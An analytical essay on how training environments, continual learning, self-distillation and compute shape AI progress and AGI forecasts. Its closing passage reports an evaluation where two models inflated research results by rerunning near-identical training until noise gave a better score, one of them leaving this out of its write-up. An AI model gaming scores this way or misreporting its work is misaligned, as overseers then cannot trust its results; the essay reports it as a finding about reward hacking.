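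Synthetic worlds are also tidier than real ones, because their users say what they mean and their tools always work. Meituan measured the effect of this tidiness by adding vague requests and failing tools to its tests. Ordinary training had raised the score on the standard τ²-bench by 8.3 points, but it raised the score on the messy version by only 3.4, from 58.8% to 62.2%. Adding such trouble to the training environments as well brought the messy score to 67.1% without lowering the standard score. Developers can therefore fix this fault once they notice it, but Meituan had to study real use to learn which kinds of trouble to add.

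### Paying for environments with compute

If machines can make environments, a lab can turn compute into tasks, but evaluating those tasks also takes compute. Gandhi and colleagues' filter has o3 attempt each candidate task 16 times and rejects half the candidates, so it uses 32 attempts per surviving task. For tasks of 500,000 tokens, at the $7.50 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues assume, the filter alone would cost $240 per surviving task, which is within the range that labs pay for a task made by people. For short tasks it would cost far less. SPADE's agent plays each game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, so measuring regret increases the number of plays by a quarter.

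The conversion also depends on having a capable model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Shen and colleagues' tasks, and o3 decided which of Gandhi and colleagues' tasks were possible. A model can sometimes write tasks it can't solve, because making a problem is often easier than solving it, as Yudkowsky argued against Ngo. Breaking a working program takes less skill than repairing it, and a copied program comes with the answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5's pass rate fell to zero as the tasks went through their 15 stages, even though each task had a working solution. Some of those tasks may have been unfair rather than hard, because a task with a working solution can still depend on a hidden convention, as Shen and colleagues found. While developing the system, Fan and colleagues had people review the accepted tasks, then added automatic checks for the flaws the reviewers found.

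For work that a program can both simulate and grade, automation has therefore replaced much of the shortage of environments with a need for compute and good models. A better architecture or algorithm lets a model learn more from each environment and also build better ones. This weakens Ngo's case, since progress outside environment design would relieve the shortage he feared, much as self-play did for Go.

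In January 2026, however, Kourabi and Patel found that labs still relied mainly on paid human experts to write the rules for grading professional work, although some companies were trying to have models write them. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their designer can't write a world more complex than its underlying model can express. A language model can easily write a game about scheduling a hospital's night shifts, but someone still has to ask the people who do the scheduling whether the game resembles their job.

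## Skills that cannot be practised in a simulator

Fixing a software bug suits reinforcement learning because a model can attempt the repair a thousand times from the same starting point. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy listed three conditions for this kind of practice (quoted in Willison, 2025). The environment has to be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start; *efficient*, so that a model can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each one. A lot of valuable work fails at least one of these conditions.

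| Skill | Same starting point each time? | Time to a result | Clear success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in a container | Yes | Minutes | Yes, if the tests are good |
| Ordering from a live website | No, because stock and page layouts change | Minutes | Yes |
| Winning a court case | No | Months or years | Yes |
| Building a company | No | Years | Partly |

### Why computer use lagged behind coding

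In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, used these conditions to explain why models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding or mathematics. This had puzzled him because it is easy to check whether an agent has placed an order or filed a tax return. He mentions several possible causes, including a lack of good visual data in pretraining and the length of video, an hour of which takes up about a million tokens. But he thinks people underrate another cause, which is that a lab can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon will detect and block them. The lab can train them on copies of websites instead, but those are laborious to build.

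Business, law and politics are harder still. Nobody can found the same company a thousand times with one decision changed, and when the company succeeds or fails years later, thousands of decisions might explain it. Suppose a new way of campaigning raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,560 elections fought each way, or about 3,100 in total. That many attempts is an ordinary amount of practice in a coding environment, but collecting that many elections from the US House of Representatives would take about 14 years, even if every race took part.

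AI agents have become much better at using computers since then. OSWorld-Verified is a set of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes each. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 86.0% of the time in August 2026, and the best specialised system reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Longer tasks are a better test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and reacting to a message that arrives halfway through.

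In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of these tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% for partial credit, although Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. So the lag Patel described is shrinking quickly, at least on copies of websites. The obstacle Patel says slows training also affects testing. XLANG Lab had to build its own versions of 31 web services because live sites change their layout, block bots and can't return to an earlier state.

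He expected fast progress once AIs could build such copies themselves. The scores fit that prediction, but the labs don't publish enough about their training to show whether better copies were the reason.

### From short tasks to long ones

An agent can't get much practice at winning lawsuits from a copy of a website. Either its skills have to transfer from tasks it can practise, or it has to learn more from each real experience. Both depend on how well the agent learns, not just on the environments it trains in.

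The labs are mostly relying on transfer. They hope that a model will learn general habits from millions of checkable tasks, such as trying another approach when one fails, and apply them to work that nobody can simulate. A more modest hope is that what a model learns on short tasks will transfer to long ones.

The two OSWorld tests give some idea of how well skills hold up over time. The median long task takes a person 48 times as long as the median short one. If it were simply 48 short tasks in a row, an agent that succeeded at 83.5% of them, as Opus 4.8 did, would complete the whole chain with probability

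0.835^48 ≈ 0.02%

Opus 4.8 actually completed 20.6%, the rate expected if it got each two-minute stretch right 96.8% of the time. This calculation is crude, since a long task also gives an agent time to notice and repair mistakes, but it shows that performance declines far less than simple chaining would suggest. It also helps explain the later gains, because raising the success rate per stretch from 96.8% to 98.2% is enough to double the completion rate.

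The agents' completion rate fell towards zero on the longest tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that they seldom had trouble with clicking or coding, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Two-minute tasks give agents little practice at avoiding or correcting these mistakes.

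This is evidence about how finished models perform, and nobody outside the labs knows how long their training tasks were. A proper experiment would train two models with the same compute, one only on tasks of a few minutes and the other on a mixture that included day-long tasks. It would then test both on a new kind of day-long task. DeepMind's AdA experiments were a small version of this, and in them a longer memory helped only the agents that had trained with more tries.

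Patel takes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a hint that skills may not transfer. Amodei said that a model may do worse if a company trains it on short inputs and then runs it on long ones. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was explaining why performance drops on long inputs. That explanation is weak evidence about whether office tasks prepare a model to run a business.

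Evidence also suggests that a task's length alone is no barrier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But a proof checker can check whether a step is valid within moments, while a new company may wait a year to find out whether its first hire was a mistake. Karpathy said in a 2026 talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that models excel in the areas that labs chose for reinforcement learning and struggle outside their training data. He still expects that everything can eventually be automated, and that ease of checking mainly determines the order.

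### Learning from the world instead

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that agents should learn from real experience, because human writing will soon run out as a source of good new data and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. An agent trained only on the human thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, and it would have needed experiments to find out otherwise.

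Silver and Sutton want agents to have streams of experience that last for months or years, and to learn from the consequences of their actions rather than from a person's judgement of those actions. In a health assistant meant to improve someone's fitness, for example, a neural network would combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and would change how it combined them if the user became unhappy with the results. Silver and Sutton expect no shortage of such signals, which could also include profits, exam results, error rates and carbon dioxide readings.

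The signals are plentiful, but most of them are slow and hard to interpret. Someone's heart rate can fall because of the assistant's advice, a holiday or a new job, and the assistant can't replay the month to find out which. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the essay's main success story, doesn't have this problem. It began with around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system, which is about as easy to reset as an environment can be. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier agents never moved from simulators to open-ended reality, and that physical experiments take time however clever the agent is.

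Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They defend the *big world hypothesis* in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises Javed's version as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best behaviour even with infinite data.

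If this is right, an agent should never stop learning. For example, a shop might sell 100 coats a day for half the year and none for the other half. If an agent is too simple to represent seasons, its best permanent forecast is 50, which is wrong by 50 every day, and more data would not help. If it kept adjusting its forecast to recent sales instead, it would be badly wrong only for a short time after each change.

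Sutton also concludes that training on synthetic data is a big mistake. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'* quotes him arguing that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" and that nobody can make synthetic data for "other people's minds". The first argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a simulation can leave out most of the world and still be useful. MuZero's model of Go, for example, predicted only what its search needed. The Next Web adds that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that models don't seem to degrade when synthetic text supplements human text rather than replacing it. But synthetic data works best in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Sutton's argument about minds is stronger, because a language model can play a typical angry customer without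 knowing why a particular customer is angry.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for a simulated environment for studying continual learning, in which a bigger agent always does better and the best possible agent of limited size never stops learning. Breakout is unsuitable because an agent that has mastered it has nothing left to learn.

### Keeping a network able to learn

An agent that learns for years also needs a network that can keep learning, and standard networks often can't. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling apart photographs of two kinds of thing, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, although the tasks had not become harder.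 A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Many of the units in its network had stopped responding.

Their remedy is *continual backpropagation*. After each ordinary update of the weights, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It updates a running score for how much each unit contributes: u = 0.99 × (old u) + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output) × (total size of its outgoing weights).
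2. It exempts new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful.
3. Every so often it replaces the lowest-scoring of the others. In a layer of 512 units this happened about once every 200 updates.
4. The replacement gets random incoming weights, so it may respond to something new. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does.

For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights that total 0.05 contributes 0.1, while one with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 3 contributes 1.5. The first unit is more likely to be removed.

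With this change, the networks kept their ability to learn new photographs. In another test, a standard network learned 100 types of image, five at a time, and ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed that deficit. When combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also let the ant keep adapting as the friction of the floor changed. In several experiments, that penalty alone preserved much of the ability to learn, so the full algorithm may not always be necessary.

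Sutton, a co-author of the paper, goes further on the podcast. Sequoia Capital reports him as saying that the ideas behind the algorithm make *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, "totally curable". The paper doesn't show that, because it studies the ability to learn new things. In the 100-image test, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old images so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. They also didn't test language models, which would have cost too much. The algorithm does little to help when experience is scarce. The ant had 2 million steps to adjust to each new floor, far more practice than anyone can get at mergers.

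Sutton also thinks deep learning needs more than small repairs. He calls its current form "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. This is harsher than his essay with Silver, which said that today's technology was a good enough foundation if combined with the right algorithms. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his own proposal, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own adjustable learning speed. Despite its name, much of the proposal concerns the learning algorithm. There is some evidence that the kind of network matters as well. Lewandowski et al. found that deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear ones did better as they grew (*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*).

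### Whether a long memory would be enough

Patel describes, but doesn't accept, the argument that a model's weights may not need to change after training. On this view, inefficient training matters little because a lab trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. It matters more how fast the model learns within a session, from the text in its context, and that keeps improving. Many employees take six months to become useful. If six months of work fitted into the context, a model with good general habits from RLVR could learn the job there.

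Recent models make this more plausible. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of recalling eight items hidden in inputs of between half a million and a million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI also lets it keep notes and search earlier parts of a job when its context fills up. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI used its own harness, and small grid games are very different from work at a law firm, but Astra learned quickly from little experience with no change to its weights.

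Memory is one difficulty. For every token in the context, a Transformer stores intermediate results that it consults later. Patel compares the size of this store with the space available in the weights, using Meta's Llama 3 70B as the example:

- **In context:** 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits.
- **In weights:** 70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion training tokens, or about 0.075 bits per token.

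The ratio is about 35 million to one. At 320 kilobytes per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the model. If an employee's work came to 100,000 tokens a day, six months of it would take up about four terabytes.

Patel's description of the ratio as a difference in information is misleading, because the token itself carries only about 17 bits and the other 2.6 million are stored mainly for quick access. Llama is also an old design, and DeepSeek's models already store much less per token. The practical problem is that somebody still has to pay for every user's memory.

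Patel also objects that what a model learns in a session disappears afterwards. He estimates that labs use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, and hardly any of that work improves the model. People compress their working experience into intuitions rather than remembering every word, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise. He therefore wants models to keep what they learn from sessions in their weights, but ordinary training needs too much data for that. The coding tool Cursor has a model that learns from its users, but it learns only to predict which edits they will accept. It also learns from over 400 million requests a day, more than one accountant's office will ever produce.

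He still doubts that architecture is the obstacle, because researchers already have several working ways to shrink what a model stores about its context. He suspects the obstacle is the loss function, the rule that turns one session's lessons into a change in the weights. If so, the learning algorithm would be the binding constraint, whereas Byrnes considers language models the wrong kind of system.

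### Turning a session into a weight update

The rule that Patel finds most promising is *on-policy self-distillation*. Here the teacher is not a stronger model but the same one, because a model usually does better once it has seen some feedback. "On-policy" means that it trains on its own attempts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example:

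1. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n.
2. The feedback is "Don't include n."
3. The same model rereads its answer with the feedback in view and works out how likely it would now be to write each token. This better-informed version acts as the teacher.
4. For each token the algorithm computes A = log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it).
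5. It then adjusts the weights so that the model without the feedback behaves more like the teacher.

If the feedback cuts the probability of the faulty "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.1, then A = log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1, and the model becomes less likely to write it. Where the feedback doesn't change the probability, A is zero and the model's behaviour stays the same. Unlike the usual algorithm, self-distillation can learn from a single attempt, so it suits tasks that the learner can't repeat.

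In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for the usual algorithm, and matched that algorithm's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On very hard problems, it needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find a solution, because it could learn from error messages before its first success. The method is therefore more sample-efficient, but these experiments used an environment that allows unlimited attempts.

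In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) replaced the feedback with expert demonstrations. Their model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another and kept the earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on each new skill damaged the previous ones. It also learned about disasters that happened after its original training, and answered 98% of indirect questions about them, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the method took about 2.5 times as much compute, and some forgetting remained. It also needs a model already good at learning from its context. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but seven points better on one with 14 billion. Better models therefore learn more from the same experience, as they did from the same levels in CoinRun.

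In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to learning on the job. They trained small models on 14,000 logged conversations, treating each user's next message as feedback on the answer before it. One model's score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and most of the other gains were similarly small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in those conversations, so the small models were learning from other models' mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that a model could adapt to one person's preferences, but that person was simulated.

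In self-distillation, how well the model learns depends on the feedback its teacher is given. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that a critique of each step in the model's own reasoning outperformed a correct solution by 5.27 points. A correct solution differs from the model's reasoning in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right.

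A startup that fails gets no such critique. Suppose an agent redesigns a shop's logo, and sales rise that month because a competitor has closed. If the agent credits the logo, self-distillation will train that mistake into its weights. The method preserves what a model concludes from a session but provides no way to check whether those conclusions are correct.

### Rehearsing in a simulation the model builds

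A more speculative idea, which Patel calls *dreaming*, is for an agent to turn a little real experience into a lot of practice. EfficientZero did this in Atari games by playing dozens of imagined steps for each real one. For an agent at work, the process might go like this:

1. The agent does the real job for a while and records what happens.
2. It writes a simulation of the job, including the software, the colleagues and the customers.
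3. It tries many strategies there and reinforces those that work.
4. It returns to the real job with its new weights.
5. Where events differ from what the simulation predicted, it corrects the simulation.

Silver and Sutton want something similar, a *world model* that predicts the effects of an agent's actions and that the agent keeps updating. Language models can already write usable practice worlds. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* produced 1,000 of them for everyday situations, with an average of 35 tools each. Copying a particular workplace is harder. When XLANG Lab had a language model propose tasks for OSWorld 2.0, the proposals included unrealistic documents and sequences of unrelated steps, and they didn't account for other valid solutions. Trained people ended up writing about 90% of the tasks.

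An agent that practises in an inaccurate simulation can learn the wrong action. Suppose a shop's agent rehearses a 10% price rise in a simulation that assumes 5% of customers will leave. Revenue rises by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), so the price rise looks profitable. If 15% would really leave, revenue falls by 6.5% (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). More rehearsals will only make the agent surer of its plan, because they all repeat the same assumption.

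Practice in a simulator helps most when an agent already knows the rules and needs to work out their consequences, as in Go. An agent that sets a shop's prices cannot work out how many customers would leave if it raised them, however much compute it has. It has to raise some real prices to find out, and it may lose customers by doing so.

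## What each answer implies for forecasts of AGI

Forecasters often estimate how much computing power it would take to train AGI and then work out when a lab could afford that much. This assumes that the environments will be ready when the computing power is. Suppose a forecaster expects the compute to be affordable in 2032, and suitable environments take eight years to build. If nobody starts on them until the compute is affordable, AGI comes in 2040. If the work began in 2026, AGI comes in 2034, two years later than the forecast.

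If Byrnes is right that the necessary architecture or learning algorithm is missing, AGI has to wait for someone to discover it, and trends in compute or the number of tasks are little help in predicting when that will happen. Progress afterwards could be sudden, because he guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough for human-level AI. If Ngo is right, progress should be more gradual, with AI getting better at each kind of work as people find a way to train AI for it.

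### Biological anchors

The best-known compute-based forecast is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 methods, then projected falling costs, better algorithms and rising budgets. The median date was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later.

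The report treats compute as the scarcest input. It largely assumes that a lab able to pay for the training run could also get the data and environments with a few years of work. This simplification is reasonable under the easy paths hypothesis, but it leaves out the main difficulty under the hard paths hypothesis. Shah had expected AGI later than others did partly for that reason.

Feedback does enter the estimate, through a quantity called the *effective horizon length*. This is how much experience a model needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to its weights was an improvement. Experience is counted in seconds of the model's own thinking. In simplified form,

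training compute = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of samples

With round numbers close to Cotra's central ones, a model running at 10^16 operations per second needs about 10^15 samples:

| What the model gets feedback on | Horizon | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | 1 second | 10^31 operations |
| A task of about 17 minutes | 1,000 seconds | 10^34 operations |
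| A project of about 12 days | 1 million seconds | 10^37 operations |

Each row needs a thousand times as much compute as the one above. Cotra assumed that hardware prices and the compute needed for a given result would each halve roughly every two and a half years. At a fixed budget, needing a thousand times as much compute therefore delays the predicted arrival of AGI by about 12 years.

The horizon length therefore already reflects part of the dispute about environments. If someone finds a way to reliably score each 17-minute piece of a 12-day project, the horizon and the compute required both fall a thousandfold. A compute-based forecast can therefore be too late as well as too early. The labs have mostly tried to avoid long horizons by pretraining on text, where feedback comes with every token, and adding a smaller amount of training on longer tasks. Cotra considered this possibility,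 which is one reason the report puts some weight on short horizons.

We can roughly check the top row. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year since 2020 (a central estimate discussed below), matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 4 × 10^31 operations. This is more than the amount required in the one-second forecast, yet the best AI agents still fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Either the relevant horizon is longer, something other than compute is missing, or the numbers are wrong. The numbers could easily be wrong, because if the yearly gain were twofold instead of sixfold, the same run would fall short by a factor of more than 150.

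#### The cost of a world to evolve in

Another of Cotra's anchors is evolution. The calculation takes an average population of 10^21 animals, most of them about as simple as a nematode worm, gives each nervous system 10^4 operations per second, and runs them for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Critics object that this estimate counts the computation for nervous systems but not for their environments. A worm needs soil to crawl through, food to find and other animals to avoid. If simulating each worm's share of those surroundings took a million operations per second, the total would be about 10^43 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate also leaves out the environment.

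The objection is sound, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Many worms can share one patch of simulated soil, and a designer could leave out most of the physics. Evolution was also an inefficient way to search for intelligence, so the total computation needed might be far below 10^41 operations, even including the environment. The objection most weakens the use of this anchor as a rough upper limit. A lab that could run 10^41 operations on neural networks would still need to know which world to simulate, and might not have enough compute to simulate it.

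### Whether better environments would cause a jump

By 2025 some people in the field expected the shortage of environments to end abruptly. They argued that AI companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor tasks, so capabilities would leap once the companies got good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements would help continue the trend rather than break it.

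The same reasoning applies to advances other than better environments. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, most of which look enormous to the people working on them. The trend would have slowed without them, so another one is no reason to expect it to speed up. Greenblatt counts perhaps two exceptions in about 20 years that did speed up the trend: deep learning at scale, starting in 2012, and possibly the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1.

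Smooth progress is compatible with environments being the binding constraint. If labs loosen that constraint by about the same amount every year, progress can be smooth yet depend entirely on their continuing to do so.

#### A billion dollars of environments

Greenblatt estimated that the relevant companies were spending up to tens of billions of dollars in 2025, with OpenAI at around $30 billion and Anthropic nearer $6 billion. A twentieth of $20 billion is $1 billion, which would buy any one of these:

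- 10 million environments at $100 each, or about an hour of a decent software engineer's time
- 1 million at $1,000 each
- 100,000 at $10,000 each

A second calculation starts from the compute that each environment uses. If one long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1, and a lab makes 100 to 1,000 attempts, training on a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000. The lab could reasonably spend a similar amount on creating the task, particularly if several training runs can use it.

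A commenter pointed out that Mechanize had assumed $7.50 per attempt. Greenblatt answered that many training tasks are smaller and that public prices can easily be three times what the compute costs a lab. He thought Mechanize's forecast of what labs would pay for an average environment within a year was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Four months later, prices were lower than Mechanize had predicted, but mostly by less than that.

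He also expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they have an industrial process for buying compute but can't quickly buy far more good environments. This partly supports Ngo and matches what suppliers told Barber and Denain.

#### The objections

One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so the gains were still to come. Greenblatt replied that companies would divert the effort from other work that was nearly as useful, and that the trend already includes the benefit of such shifts because companies change their priorities all the time.

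Another argument for a sudden jump in progress is that companies keep botching their largest training runs and will leap ahead when they stop. Greenblatt thinks they will probably always botch some, since each run is bigger than anything they have tried. Even a complete fix would give at most a fourfold gain in effective compute, or about half a year of progress. After an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, there were rumours that the company had found a much better way to verify answers. Greenblatt guessed that this would add less than three months' worth of progress in software engineering.

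The most relevant objection to Ngo's argument is that AIs might soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expected AIs to help people build mediocre environments first, with no sudden threshold. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so an AI would need to succeed at 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do this mostly alone. He expected AIs to reach that level in about three years, around September 2028.

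Models were writing environments in bulk within months of that forecast, as Meituan's 10,000 sets of tools show. But people designed the pipelines, and many of the environments were too easy or too tidy. This looks more like the gradual change Greenblatt described than a threshold.

#### The trend since then

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The rise has been close to a straight line, as Greenblatt would expect, but steeper than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024. Greenblatt had allowed only that reinforcement learning probably caused "somewhat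 above trend progress". However, the change came several months before the first reasoning model, and the paper's method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Progress after September 2025 seems to have been faster than Greenblatt forecast. He extrapolated that in three years AIs would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of task AIs can handle doubles every five months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, his forecast implies that they would reach 16-hour tasks in spring 2027. An essay on the Chinese site 53AI quotes METR, which evaluates AI models, as finding that Claude Mythos Preview could already work for "at least" 16 hours in 2026.

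There was a break in the trend, at least at OpenAI, but part of it came from pretraining, so it doesn't show that better environments caused a jump. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Tasks used only for reinforcement learning can't affect this measure. Greenblatt's narrower claim about environments has held up better than his general expectation of steady progress.

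### What counts as algorithmic progress

Choosing between Ngo and Byrnes would be easier if someone had measured how much of recent progress came from better architectures. Researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement compute explains and call the rest "algorithmic progress", which doesn't isolate the contribution of architectures.

Ho and colleagues use the formula

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

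They estimate k, the benefit of extra compute, from families of Llama models that differ in size but share a recipe. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. Even with more data on k, the formula would not separate algorithms from data, because Ho and colleagues include both in the "recipe", and b rises whenever a model gets better without more compute. If a lab replaced 10,000 broken tasks with good ones and changed nothing else, the formula would count any improvement as algorithmic progress.

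The result also depends on the scale of the test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a lab trains a model on 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the lab instead tests the new methods at last year's smaller scale of 10^25, the gain might be only 2.5 times, because some methods work better in larger runs. The same architecture can therefore look more or less important depending on how much compute the lab used to test it.

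#### Separating data from models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to measure how much better data and better models each contributed to pretraining progress. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each period between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models, including changes to the architecture and the learning algorithm, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

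If text counts as an environment, as Ngo and Byrnes both assumed, this is direct evidence that improving the environment did more than improving the architecture. The two gains were also mostly independent. The sum of the data and model effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so there was little of the complementarity found in CoinRun.

But the largest of these runs used 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less room to store it. They also think the main value of architecture research was to make huge training runs possible, which a comparison of small runs can't show. And the experiment covers only pretraining, not tasks for reinforcement learning.

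#### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A reply adds that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

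These numbers weaken the case for forecasts based on compute alone, but they aren't evidence for architecture over environments. If compute explains less of the improvement, other factors explain more of it, and those factors include the training tasks.

The losses are more informative when set beside capability scores. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists both. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Some OpenAI models fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two comparison:

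| | Without large-scale reasoning training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No model listed |

A better pretrained model added 10 points, while training the model to reason added 22. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half. OpenAI achieved it with hardly any change in pretraining loss and, if Kourabi and Patel are right that o3 was built on GPT-4o, without a new architecture.

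The 22 points still combine the effects of new tasks and graders, a new learning algorithm, more compute for training, and more time to think before answering. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. The empty cell would show whether the stronger pretrained model gained more than 22 points from the same reasoning training, as it should if better pretraining and reasoning training are complements.

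### Which shortage AI might relieve first

Forecasts now depend heavily on how soon AI will do AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. If he is right, AI could relieve both the environment and architecture constraints, and which one binds first would matter mainly for the next few years.

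#### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models can make an algorithmic discovery on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours but no internet access. Each had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. The standard for comparison was Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation from feedback, which was too recent for either model to have seen.

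On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. This is reward hacking in a research setting. AI research seems well suited to reinforcement learning because experiments produce a score, but a model can learn to game that score too.

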